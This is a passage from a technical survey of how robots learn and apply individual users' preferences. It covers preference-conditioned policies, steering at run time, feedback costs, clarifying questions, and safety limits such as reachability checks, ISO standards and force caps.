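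*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general robot model that takes several such settings at once. During training, its prompt can include the length of the demonstration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. This addresses the problem of imitating dropped screwdrivers, because the model can learn from a failed attempt that is labelled as a failure. Removing this information from the prompts made the model worse at every task in the comparison.

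At run time, Ai and colleagues always ask for the highest quality, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of demonstrations reached. They chose these settings to get the best performance, not to suit one person's taste. A user who finds a fast arm alarming could presumably ask for a lower speed, but the experiments didn't test this.

Users can also name the settings themselves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people compare robot runs on any quality they could describe, such as speed or carefulness. For a task of putting toast on a plate, people used 41 different descriptions. A reward model learned a separate score for each quality, and the policy learned to match a given list of scores. Unlike the other policies in this section, this one depends on learned rewards during training, but it never adds them together.

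Keeping the scores separate allowed combinations that were not in the demonstrations. In one simulation, the demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on a left-hand peg both quickly and slowly, but on a right-hand peg only slowly. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right-hand peg, the policy did so faster than in any demonstration for that peg.

Someone still has to choose the target scores. If the robot can't be both very fast and very careful, asking for a high score on both doesn't specify which to prioritize. A prompt whose task and preference conflict has the same problem. Torne and colleagues leave automatic selection of these scores to future work.

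### Steering a policy while it runs

All these policies need training data that describes how the robot did each task. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) distinguishes this kind of training from steering at run time, which changes a policy's output without changing its parameters. *VLS* (2026) argues for leaving the original policy unchanged and letting only the current constraints alter its behaviour, partly because guidance from a separately learned score can pull the policy towards whatever that score favours.

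Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, steer a two-part policy. The upper part is a state machine, a map of the task's phases, such as reaching and grasping, and the possible transitions between them. The lower part is a controller that turns each phase into movement. When a user states a preference, a model that processes images and text translates it into a formal rule, and the system removes every route through the map that breaks the rule.

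An allowed route may still be physically impossible. For example, a robot that has learned to drop cans into a bin might grasp them from above, which leaves too little room to slide one onto a shelf. The system therefore replays stored demonstrations through the edited map and discards those that no longer fit. The unchanged controller then bases its movements on the remaining actions.

On average, the robot followed preferences successfully 70.9% of the time in simulation and 92.5% on a real arm, better than π0.5 with the preference in its prompt. But the preference has to be something the map can express, such as which object to use or what to do first. A request to wipe a little more gently would be hard to state this way.

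When the designer can measure the preference as a cost, a method can adjust the movements themselves, as Jia and How's priority order does. In their household tasks, it raised the arm's success rate from 72% to 81%. It also reduced the average distance that the arm carried objects through areas it should have avoided, from 41 cm to 35 cm. Choosing among the policy's own proposals without adjusting them left this distance at 40 cm.

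Adjusting the movements requires predicting accurately where the arm will go. The arm carried out only a fraction of each command, so a simple calculation predicted a typical movement of 31.5 cm when the real one was 9.8 cm. Jia and How had to correct for this before the steering could work properly.

### Amplifying a preference

A policy that accepts a preference as an input can also exaggerate it. In classifier-free guidance, the policy computes its output once with the preference and once without, then extends the difference:

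output = without + w × (with − without)

When w is 1, the result is the ordinary output with the preference. In a simplified example, the robot normally lifts a bowl 15 cm and the preference raises this to 16 cm. Setting w to 5 would raise it to 20 cm, which may be higher than any lift in the training data.

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to reach behaviour that a trained policy almost never produces, which is difficult for methods that stay close to the old policy. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the user selects the ones they like best. The policy then trains on those attempts as examples of the preference and on all successful attempts as examples of ordinary behaviour. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two, and the new policy produces the next batch.

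After three rounds of 50 attempts, a real arm lifted a cube to 19.8 cm on its way to a plate, up from 10.7 cm at the start. It still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. In simulation, early rounds with π0.5 achieved about half of the total change and also mostly kept success above 90%. Pushing further reduced success by 20% to 30%, and in one task with a different policy, success fell to roughly 30%.

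The number w is another weight. In the underlying theory, a trajectory's new log-probability is its old log-probability plus w times a score for the preference, up to a constant, which is the same form as the sums in residual Q-learning. In the simulations with π0.5, Rho and colleagues ranked only successful attempts, so a failed attempt could never count as preferred. The robot still succeeded less often, because guidance took it beyond the situations in which it had learned to do the task.

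Steering reduced task success less when the demonstrations were more varied. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 to carry a bowl at an average height of 15 cm, one on demonstrations ranging from 14 to 16 cm and the other on demonstrations ranging from 12.5 to 17.5 cm. After steering, the first reached about 20 cm and succeeded roughly half the time, while the second reached about 24 cm and succeeded more than 85% of the time.

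## How quickly a robot can adapt to a new person

Suppose a household robot has a new user who wants tools handed over handle first. With Text2Interaction, one instruction can change the next handover, after a wait for the language model to respond. With FLoRA, the user would first have to make 100 or more comparisons, and the robot would then need further training in simulation.

Adapting to a new person takes computing time and engineering work as well as the user's time. The robot has to process each request, and some methods have to retrain a policy for each person, so the user can't see the effect of an answer straight away. Before any of this, engineers have to write constraints, choose features or train basic skills. A method that needs little input from the user may simply need more of this engineering work. That is often worthwhile, because engineers do the work once for many users,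 but it means we can't compare methods by counting answers alone.

### Learning the manner without relearning the task

Many methods use a person's comparisons to teach the robot both the task and the preference. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes comparisons, because the basic task is often the same for everyone. Their method, PbARL, starts with a policy that can already do the task and leaves it unchanged.

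In each state, this policy proposes ten actions, ranked by probability. A second network, the encoder, modifies each one, and a reward model trained on the user's comparisons ranks the results. Training keeps the modified actions close to the originals while bringing the two rankings into agreement. The designer has to weight these two aims, so PbARL still trades the old behaviour against the preference. For feeding and drinking, agreement between the rankings had 1.5 times the weight of staying close to the original actions.

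In simulation, a robot arm fed people, helped them drink and scratched an itch. A program simulated three types of user (neutral, cautious and impatient) and answered 5,000 comparisons for each combination of task and user type. The table shows averages over the nine combinations.

| Method | Task success | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 81% | 13.0 |
| Training from scratch with a rough task reward | 32% | 14.9 |
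| Fine-tuning on the preference reward | 64% | 44.2 |
| PbARL | 76% | 50.7 |

Training from scratch did much better in its original study, which used 50,000 comparisons. The preference reward in the table comes from the learned reward model, so it doesn't independently measure what the simulated users wanted.

Wang and colleagues then tested feeding with eight real people. Each compared ten pairs of movements on the real arm and another 190 on video, and the robot trained on their answers in simulation. Participants were significantly more satisfied with PbARL than with the original policy or plain fine-tuning. They found the fine-tuned robot more personalised than the original but no more satisfying, perhaps because it sometimes stopped with the spoon too far from their mouth. So 200 answers can be enough for a user to notice a benefit, but only after the session in which they give them.

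### Features that a robot can reuse

A robot could need even fewer answers from users if it kept what it learned from earlier preferences. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) give the example of a robot working near a stove. Its distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold, whether the user cares more about safety or speed. Their method learns this effect of context separately from what the user prefers, so the robot doesn't have to relearn it for each new preference.

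The robot shows the user two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The user can also answer that they are equal, for example if the stove is off in both. The robot uses the answers to adjust the feature, then learns from ordinary comparisons how much weight to give each adjusted feature.

With simulated users, the robot first asked 100 questions if context affected one feature, or 300 if it affected all three. It could then learn a new preference from five to ten comparisons, with up to 15% better accuracy than the best alternative. With 300 feature questions and ten comparisons per preference, learning one preference requires 310 answers, while learning ten requires 400, an average of 40 each.

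A robot can adapt to a new person faster if that person can use features that someone else has already taught it. In a study with 12 people, six wanted roughly the same relationship between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations. Seven of the 12 agreed about the stove, so a shared starting point would have suited only about half of them.

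Each participant answered 100 questions for each of two features, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes that also included training. Their ratings of the learned features improved significantly between 25 and 50 questions, then levelled off. They judged the features on a screen, so the study doesn't show how much they would have liked the robot's behaviour.

### Borrowing answers from similar people

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose training a few policies for groups of users instead of one for each person, mainly to reduce the work of checking policies before release. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be hard to repeat for every user.

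PREC first learns a common description of robot movements from everyone's data, without using their opinions. It then assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their answers, retrains the group rewards, and repeats both steps. People outside a group also have a small influence on its reward, which keeps the reward of a small group from fitting its members' answers too closely.

Kim and colleagues compared sharing a few policies among users with giving each user a separate policy. They used simulated walking and running tasks with 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. Average satisfaction was higher with three or five shared policies, both across all users and among the least satisfied 30%. These advantages largely remained when the researchers corrupted up to 28% of the labels. Separate policies should become more competitive as each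 person supplies more data.

A robot might need very few answers from a newcomer to place them in a group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one group's reward gives each of the newcomer's answers a probability of 0.8, while the other's gives 0.4. After five answers, the odds in favour of the first group are 32 to 1. But the main experiments used the same users whose labels had trained the policies, so they don't test how well this works for newcomers. A newcomer whose preferences fit no group would get a poor match even if the robot found it quickly.

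There is some evidence from real people that pooling helps. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) used data from 444 people, who each gave about 21 ratings of how appropriate it would be for a robot to do things like vacuuming or carrying drinks in a given scene. Adding a model of individual tastes to its strongest general model raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. Accuracy improved fastest with the first ratings. However, no robot acted on these predictions.

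### Learning without retraining

A language model can use a new preference as soon as it appears in the prompt. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) use this in ICLHF, a system for household chores presented in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*. When a person gives an instruction or rearranges objects, the language model records the preference this suggests and uses it in later plans. It also receives written feedback about physical problems, such as collisions. When the prompt is full, the model condenses the stored preferences into more general ones.

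In simulated table tidying with everyday objects, the similarity between the robot's learned preferences and the true ones was 0.86, compared with 0.39 for a version without the material on preference learning. The robot scored 93 for applying preferences in new scenes, compared with 89 for that version. But it scored only 26 for producing workable plans, compared with 11, on what seems to be a scale of 0 to 100. The robot could therefore learn a preference quickly and still fail to carry it out.

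These experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often invented actions that the robot couldn't perform, so a current model would probably plan much better. A real robot arm also tidied a table according to a stated preference and applied that preference to a new arrangement, but this was a small demonstration.

### Learning while the person works

People also reveal their preferences through their own actions. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot passes ingredients to someone making a pizza. If that person adds the cheese before the sauce, the robot can infer that it should bring the cheese first. Their method, PIE, treats each human action as a choice over the other available actions and combines this evidence with button presses that approve or reject what the robot does.

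After ten pizzas with simulated people, the error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 when the robot learned from both actions and buttons, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. With 21 real people who made three pizzas each, the errors were 0.85, 0.91 and 1.01 respectively, and the overall effect of the type of feedback wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Actions alone led to slightly fewer wrong robot choices than actions and buttons combined (33% compared with 36%). The researchers did the learning afterwards, so the robot didn't adapt while people were using it.

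PIE assumes that one set of preferences explains both how people act and how they want the robot to act. This is plausible for the order of ingredients but less so for speed, since someone who works quickly may still want a robot arm to move slowly. The method also adds the preference reward to the task reward with a fixed weight, and assumes the two don't conflict.

A robot that learns by observing people also needs a rule for what counts as approval. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a robot in a shopping mall and let it learn how fast and in how much detail to speak. They tried three signals of success: a high rating, a proper goodbye and a conversation of at least two turns. Each signal led the robot to favour different ways of speaking. Comparing six settings took 480 interactions per signal, which is practical with a stream of visitors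 but far too slow for one person.

### The costs side by side

The table brings together the main approaches. "Real" and "simulated" refer to the users who supplied the feedback.

| Approach | From the user | Computing for each request | Retraining for each person | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (DemPref) | 1 demonstration and 15 answers (15 real) | About 45 seconds per question | New policy | Reward features |
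| Strict priority (Jia and How) | Nothing, as the researchers wrote the preference | Adjusting and filtering paths | None | Trained policy and preference costs |
| Joint probability (Text2Interaction) | 1 instruction (18 real) | 29 seconds per language model query | None | Trained skills and code building blocks |
| Learned constraints (Silver and colleagues) | Feedback over 5 meals (60 real, online) | Solving the constraints | Personal constraints only | Fixed constraints and ways to measure preferences |
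| Adapted reward (FLoRA) | 100 to 400 comparisons (simulated) | Running the policy | Reward correction and policy | Original reward model and policy |
| Adapted actions (PbARL) | 200 comparisons (8 real) or 5,000 (simulated) | Running the policy and encoder | Reward model and encoder | Trained policy |
| Reusable features | 5 to 10 comparisons after 100 to 300 feature questions (simulated), or 100 questions per feature (12 real) | Planning with the new reward | Small reward model | Features that people can interpret |
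| Shared policies (PREC) | 50 to 100 labels (30 simulated) | Running the group's policy | None after joining a group | Other users' labels and a policy per group |
| Preference as an input (*LIBERO-PeRM*) | 1 written preference (simulated) | Running the policy | None for familiar preferences | About 40,800 demonstrations |
| Preferences in the prompt (ICLHF) | A comment or rearrangement (simulated) | Language model query and about 0.6 seconds to place objects | None | Planner and basic actions |
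| Observation (PIE) | Work on 3 pizzas (21 real) or 10 (simulated) | Updating the estimate after each action | Preference weights only | Task reward and features |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Learning which way to point a handle, for example, is easier than learning how someone likes to be fed. The table does show that the methods that need only a sentence from the user rely on extensive earlier training, either of the robot or of a language model.

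### Why language is fast and when it falls short

A comparison has two possible answers, so ten comparisons can distinguish at most 1,024 sets of preferences, even if the user never makes a mistake. A request to pass something slowly, with the handle first, can narrow the possibilities much further, because the language model has already learned from other people's writing what such words usually mean.

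This works only if people can describe what they want. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. The user might not think to mention this until it happened. Asking them to compare whole movements could reveal the dislike, if the reward model can represent the combination.

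Comparisons are also useful for movements that people can judge more easily than describe. In the human study for *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared short robot movements. In some pairs, most of them chose the movement that the programmed reward scored lower, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy. This is a reason for caution about the simulated users in the table, since a program that follows the score would have chosen the other movement.

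Even when people can describe a preference, their words may leave out when it applies. Someone who complains that the robot is too fast may want it to slow down throughout the task or only when it approaches them. The robot could settle this with one answer by showing the person both options. It therefore seems sensible to start with language and use comparisons for what remains unclear. Observation is most useful when the person is busy with the same task and their choices reveal what they want from the robot.

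### Preferences that change

A robot that adapts to someone in a single session may not stay well adapted, because the preferences it learned may not last. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over repeated sessions and often revised their first opinions as they gained experience. Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. To measure such changes, *HorizonBench* (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, before and after events in their lives.

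It is risky for a robot to react to every change, because an unusual request may apply only once. *AdaHome* (2026), a study of smart-home assistants, tested a baseline that looks up past interactions. The baseline took only 2.0 turns on average to adapt to a lasting change, but it adapted successfully in 30% of cases. Reporting the number of turns or answers without the success rate is therefore misleading.

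Exploration, which Silver and colleagues used to learn a user's tastes, can also help a system keep up when those tastes change. In *PEARL* (2026), the preferences of 75% of simulated users reversed over three rounds and then stayed fixed. In the fourth round, a method that kept exploring overtook one that always chose the current favourite, and in the tenth it led by 3.6 points.

### When the robot should ask

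Asking is worthwhile if the answer is likely to improve the robot's action by more than the question costs. Suppose the robot believes with probability p that the user wants the screwdriver handle first. A delivery in the preferred manner is worth 1, one in the wrong manner is worth s, and a question costs c. If every delivery succeeds and the answer is always clear, the robot should ask when:

(1 − p) × (1 − s) > c

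When p is 0.7 and c is 0.1, the robot should ask if s is 0.4, because the expected gain from asking is 0.18, which is greater than c. If s is 0.8, the gain is 0.06, which is less than c, so the robot should act without asking. The robot therefore needs an estimate of s, but the product of probabilities sets s to zero.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this principle with a language model. Their system generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better it could act with those answers. In a household planning test with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions as that model.

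In a question-answering test, acting first and accepting the user's correction was often as good as asking first. The same could apply to a robot that puts a book on the wrong shelf, but not to one that spills hot coffee.

A simpler rule is to ask whenever uncertainty is high enough. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compares the robot's uncertainty about the person's goal with a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then declines. This prevents a string of interruptions, but the robot may still ask about a difference that wouldn't change its next action. *MIGU* (2026) instead compares the expected value of acting on the most likely interpretation with that of asking one yes-or-no question first.

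### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would give every approach the same users, tasks and feedback budget, preferably measured in minutes because a sentence and a comparison take different amounts of effort. Each method would then control the same robot in situations it hadn't seen, and the researchers would record task success and preference satisfaction separately. They would also have to report computing time and engineering work, and ideally would test the same people again weeks later.

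Most studies are much narrower. *Pack It My Way* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly test whether a robot can learn from a particular type of feedback. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* comes closest to comparing types of feedback. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and expressed their preferences about its speed, distance and notifications in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and spoken or written comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method required 153 comparisons, and participants completed only about 41 before the 30-minute limit.

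At that pace, the 200 comparisons in the PbARL study would take almost two and a half hours, and the 5,000 in its simulations would take about 61 hours. But the kitchen study used every possible pair, and a method with well-chosen questions would have needed fewer. The questionnaire was also faster than language, which suggests that a simple menu may be enough when engineers already know which settings matter.

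The study compared how much burden each type of feedback placed on users, but not the robot behaviour each type would have produced. The PbARL study compared robot behaviour instead, but with only one type of feedback. It used the same eight people and the same 200 answers to compare two ways of training, then let participants judge the real robot.

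## Keeping people safe while behaviour is personalised

A robot that acts on a new preference within seconds can act on a misunderstood one just as quickly. The consequences depend on how the designer has handled safety. Safety can be one more term in the score that the robot maximises, a constraint that the planner must meet, or a separate layer that checks every movement regardless of the planner's output.

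If a robot's score is a weighted sum that includes safety, a preference can outweigh safety, just as it can outweigh task success. A robot that earns 1 point for presenting a screwdriver handle first and loses 10 for hitting the user will accept an extra 5% chance of a hit to earn that point, because the expected loss is only 0.5 points. A larger penalty lowers the risk the robot will accept but doesn't remove it.

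Making safety a constraint prevents the robot from trading it for a user's preferences. Silver and colleagues, for instance, let their robot explore a user's tastes only among plans that avoid collisions. But a planner usually checks its constraints before the arm moves, so a plan that passed the check can become unsafe if the user leans forward during the movement.

A separate safety layer monitors the robot as it moves. When Marta and colleagues tested Spot, its built-in collision avoidance served as this layer and had to step in on 10% to 40% of runs, depending on how the robot had learned the new preference.

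### Stopping, slow contact and limited force

The safety controller in Text2Interaction (Thumm et al.) has three modes. The stopping mode stops the robot completely before it can touch anyone. The contact mode lets the robot move slowly near a person so that it can touch them on purpose. The compliant mode makes the arm give way when pushed, which keeps the force between the gripper and the person low.

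In the stopping mode, the robot hands over the screwdriver by holding it still while the user takes it. In the contact mode, the robot can move the handle into the user's palm, which may suit someone who can't reach far.

The controller builds on earlier work with reachability analysis, a way of calculating everywhere that something could be within a given time. A typical check works like this:

1. Plan the next short movement, followed by a braking manoeuvre that would bring the robot to a stop.
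2. Calculate all the space that the robot could occupy during both, allowing for small errors in how it follows commands.
3. Calculate all the space that the person could occupy in the same time, given their measured position and an assumed top speed.
4. If the two regions don't overlap, make the movement. If they do, carry out the braking manoeuvre from the previous check.

The robot starts a movement only after a braking manoeuvre has passed the check, so it always has a safe way to stop.

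Suppose the next movement takes 0.1 seconds and braking takes another 0.15 seconds. In those 0.25 seconds, the gripper would travel 5 cm, and a person's hand moving at up to 2 metres per second could cover 50 cm. With a possible measurement error of 2 cm, the hand and the gripper could meet if they start less than 57 cm apart. The robot therefore goes ahead at 60 cm and brakes at 55 cm, even if the person is sitting still.

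In the contact mode, the regions may overlap as long as the robot would have slowed to a permitted speed before anyone could touch it.

### Choosing among preset limits

The language model in Text2Interaction chooses a mode and one of five preset groups of parameters, but doesn't write the safety limits itself. One group is for situations without interaction, one is for high-risk situations, and three are for users with different levels of experience. In the user study, participants rather than the language model chose among the last three.

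| Setting | Top joint speed (radians/s) | Contact speed limit (m/s) | Time for a quarter turn (s) | Turn while braking from top speed | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 1° | 0 |
| Intermediate | 0.40 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 1° | 9 |
| Expert | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 9° | 9 |

The quarter-turn times and braking angles are calculations for a single joint, based on the limits that Thumm and colleagues list for acceleration and for how quickly acceleration can change. A joint takes 0.10 to 0.15 seconds to brake in all three settings, because the expert setting lets it brake ten times as hard as the beginner setting does. While the joint brakes, a point 70 cm from it would travel about 10 cm in the expert setting, compared with just over 1 cm in the beginner setting.

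Nobody chose the slowest setting, although the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. Contact at 0.20 m/s involves 16 times as much energy as contact at 0.05 m/s.

The presets also limit the harm from a misread instruction. If the language model chose the expert setting for a nervous beginner, the robot would move faster than they wanted, but it still couldn't touch them at more than 0.20 m/s.

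### What the ISO standards cover

Thumm and colleagues designed their controller to follow two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218-2 covers industrial robot applications, and ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial robots that work alongside people.

A new edition of ISO 10218-2 came out in February 2025, after the study. ISO (2016) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current but now marks it as due for revision. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of the companion standard ISO 10218-1 includes safety requirements for collaborative robots that used to be in ISO/TS 15066.

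These rules are for industry. The new edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products and service robots that the public can access. It therefore covers a factory robot that passes a worker a screwdriver, but not a robot that feeds someone at home. However, ISO notes that the principles in ISO/TS 15066 can be useful for other robots.

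### The tip of the screwdriver

Thumm and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want the tip of the screwdriver to hit them. Text2Interaction could handle this request through the controller or a preference function.

With the controller, the language model would choose the stopping mode and the high-risk settings. The robot would stop before any collision, so the planner could ignore the request. The planner could even point the tip at the user for most of the movement and turn it away only at the end.

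This guarantee holds only if the sensors locate the person correctly, the person moves no faster than the assumed top speed, and the arm brakes as predicted. The controller's model of the robot also has to include the screwdriver, because otherwise the tip could stick out 10 cm beyond the space the controller checks. No controller can prevent someone from walking into the tip of a screwdriver held by a stationary robot.

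The alternative is to use the contact mode with the intermediate setting, plus a preference function that favours keeping the tip pointed away from the user throughout. The planner then treats keeping the tip away only as a probability, which it can trade against the probability of success. Suppose one handover has a 90% chance of success and a 60% chance of keeping the tip away, while another has a 50% chance of success and a 95% chance of keeping the tip away. The planner multiplies the two probabilities for each handover, getting 0.54 and 0.475, so it chooses the first, which is more likely to point the tip at the user.

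However, the controller alone may not give the user what they want. Someone who dislikes seeing a blade come towards them won't be reassured by knowing that it will stop in time. It would make sense to use the stopping mode to prevent a collision and the preference function to choose a more comfortable movement.

### Rules that a learned preference can't override

The weighted traffic rules that Karagulle and colleagues use build safety into their scoring. Each rule produces a number that is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. If a drive has to obey several rules at once, its score is the lowest of these numbers after each is multiplied by its learned weight.

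In this simplified example, a car has to stop before a line and stay below a speed limit:

| Drive | Distance short of the line (m) | Speed below the limit (km/h) | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | −0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| D | 2 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |

Drive A ranks above drive B with equal weights, and a user who prefers B can reverse this by changing the weights. But drive C crosses the line and drive D breaks the speed limit, and each violation gives a negative number. All weights are positive, so they can't make that number positive. A drive's score is its lowest number, so C and D always score below zero, and therefore below A and B.

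If a user prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, no set of weights can reproduce that answer. The method then searches for weights that fit as many of the user's other answers as possible.

The weights do affect how the method ranks drives that break a rule. In the table, C ranks above D with equal weights but below D with the learned ones. If every available drive broke a rule, preferences learned from comparisons about comfort could determine which rule the car broke. Engineers may want a separate ranking for such emergencies.

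In the pilot study, eight people per scenario chose one simulated drive from each of 50 pairs. All the drives obeyed the rules. The method learned from 35 of each person's answers and predicted the other 15. It was right 77% of the time at a stop sign and 91% of the time at a pedestrian crossing. A Bradley-Terry model scored 76% and 88%, and a support vector machine, another standard method, scored 77% and 89%.

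Karagulle and colleagues then used one participant's answers to test whether each method would rank a drive that stopped properly at the stop sign above one that didn't:

| Training data | Karagulle and colleagues' method | Bradley-Terry model | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only drives that obeyed the rules | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| With 50 pairs that included a violation | 100% | 87% | 100% |

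Without examples of violations, both standard methods did worse than guessing. Adding examples helped a lot, and the support vector machine ranked all 50 test pairs correctly, but that doesn't guarantee it will rank the next pair correctly. Karagulle and colleagues' method also scored 100%, which follows from the mathematics provided that the formula describes the rule correctly.

Participants never saw a drive that broke the rules, so the study doesn't show how much a person who likes rolling stops would mind the restriction. It also tested rankings rather than a working car. In the navigation test from *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, a simulated robot planned its route from the learned formula. Reversing one of five answers changed the route, but the rule against entering an unsafe area stayed in force.

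### Force limits as an input to the policy

Some limits need to vary with the person and the task. A hug should be gentle, while someone getting up from a chair may need firm support. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) made the force limit an input to a humanoid robot's policy, so a user can set it anywhere from 5 to 15 newtons (N) without retraining. For comparison, a half-litre bottle of water weighs about 5 N.

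The policy learns to imitate a model in which virtual springs pull the robot's hands, elbows and shoulders towards their target positions. An ordinary spring pulls harder the further it stretches, so a person who held the robot's arm back would feel a growing force. The model therefore limits the force. With a stiffness of 100 N per metre, for example, an arm held 30 cm from its target would pull with 30 N, but a 10 N limit would reduce the pull to 10 N. During training, the limit changes every five seconds so that the policy learns to respond to it.

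Lu and colleagues tested the policy on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. With the force limit set to 10 N, the arm gave way at around that force. Of two policies without an adjustable limit, one resisted until the force reached 25 N and the other until it reached 51 N. With the limit set to 5 N, the robot held a balloon without damaging it. The other policies squeezed the balloon until the robot lost its balance.

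The real robot occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 N. The policy learned the limit from a weighted sum of rewards that penalised excessive force and rewarded staying upright and tracking the target motion. The penalty applied only when the force was more than 10 N above the limit, because a stricter rule would have made the robot too cautious. The limit therefore works more like a strong preference than a guarantee. Lu and colleagues kept the whole range of settings well below the pain limits in ISO/TS 15066, so a small overshoot in a hug should affect comfort rather than safety.

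*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey by Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), covers humanoid robots that keep learning after deployment. They point out that a wrong preference about force can be a safety problem as well as a quality problem. They favour making force limits inputs because people can then easily inspect, change and reverse them.

*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) instead describes a reward for keeping contact forces within a comfortable range. The policy learns that range during training, so changing it for one user would presumably require more training.

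In *Ctrl-F* (2026), the input is the force the robot should exert, not a maximum force. This is useful for pushing and lifting, but if nothing resists, the robot's body moves away from its planned position in the direction of the force. If the robot were pressing against someone's hand and the person stopped resisting, its arm could lurch forwards, so a force command like this would still need a separate safety limit.

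A strict safety layer is also harder to build for a humanoid than for a robot arm bolted to a table. The arm can safely stop in almost any position, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on the person it is helping.

### When the limits are wrong or incomplete

A controller can enforce a limit perfectly and still hurt someone if the limit is wrong. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for each part of the body, based on studies of pain, but a robot often needs a speed limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains how the specification converts one into the other by treating human tissue as a spring. The energy of the collision must not exceed the energy that the spring can safely store:

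½μv² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the speed limit, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a force limit of 100 N, a stiffness of 50,000 N per metre and a combined mass of 2 kg, the speed limit is about 0.32 m/s. If the tissue were twice as stiff as assumed, a collision at that speed would produce 141 N.

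Whether a force is safe also depends on the tool's contact area. Lu and colleagues calculate that 15 N over 0.25 cm² produces a pressure of 60 N/cm², half the pain limit they cite for the chest. On the tip of a flat screwdriver measuring 1 mm by 5 mm, the same force would produce 300 N/cm², well above the limit.

Engineers can reduce these errors by leaving generous margins and testing each tool. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on assessing contact risk and on the shape and surfaces of the gripper or tool, according to its contents list (ISO, 2025). A force limit is also easier to test than a weight in a reward. Lu and colleagues checked their limit with a handheld force gauge and with pressure sensors on a mannequin.

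A controller that limits speed and force won't stop a robot from spilling hot coffee on someone. The planner needs its own constraints for such hazards. Missing constraints are hard to find because engineers have to think of the hazard first.

### When the sensors fail

A reachability check starts from a measured position, so it can't protect an arm that the camera doesn't see. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors, make the robot stop if it loses sensor data, and treat any space the camera can't see as possibly occupied. Each of these precautions makes the robot stop more often. In the earlier example, raising the possible measurement error from 2 cm to 12 cm would increase the required gap from 57 cm to 67 cm.

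A limit on force is a useful backup because it can work even if the robot hasn't detected the person, but Lu and colleagues think their robot may need touch sensors to control force more precisely. For personalised hugs, the robot also located people with a motion-capture system and markers on a hat, which few homes would have.

### How much speed safety costs

In the stopping mode, the robot in the example can't move closer than about half a metre to the user's hand, so the user has to reach for the screwdriver. The contact mode lets the robot finish the handover, but slowly. At the contact speed limits in Text2Interaction, the last 50 cm would take 10 seconds in the beginner setting, 3.3 seconds in intermediate and 2.5 seconds in expert.

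A robot can be safe near people without being slow everywhere, because the reachability check slows it only when someone could reach it. A low top speed applies all the time. A robot could therefore combine the expert setting's top speed with the beginner setting's contact limit, although it would have to start braking earlier. The presets changed both limits together, so the user study can't show whether participants wanted faster contact or just less waiting.

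### When the user asks for something unsafe

Users may ask for a rolling stop, a faster handover or a tighter grip without knowing the risk. The safest approach is to set some limits that no preference can override. Karagulle and colleagues' method ignores answers that favour breaking a rule, and the language model in Text2Interaction can choose only among presets.

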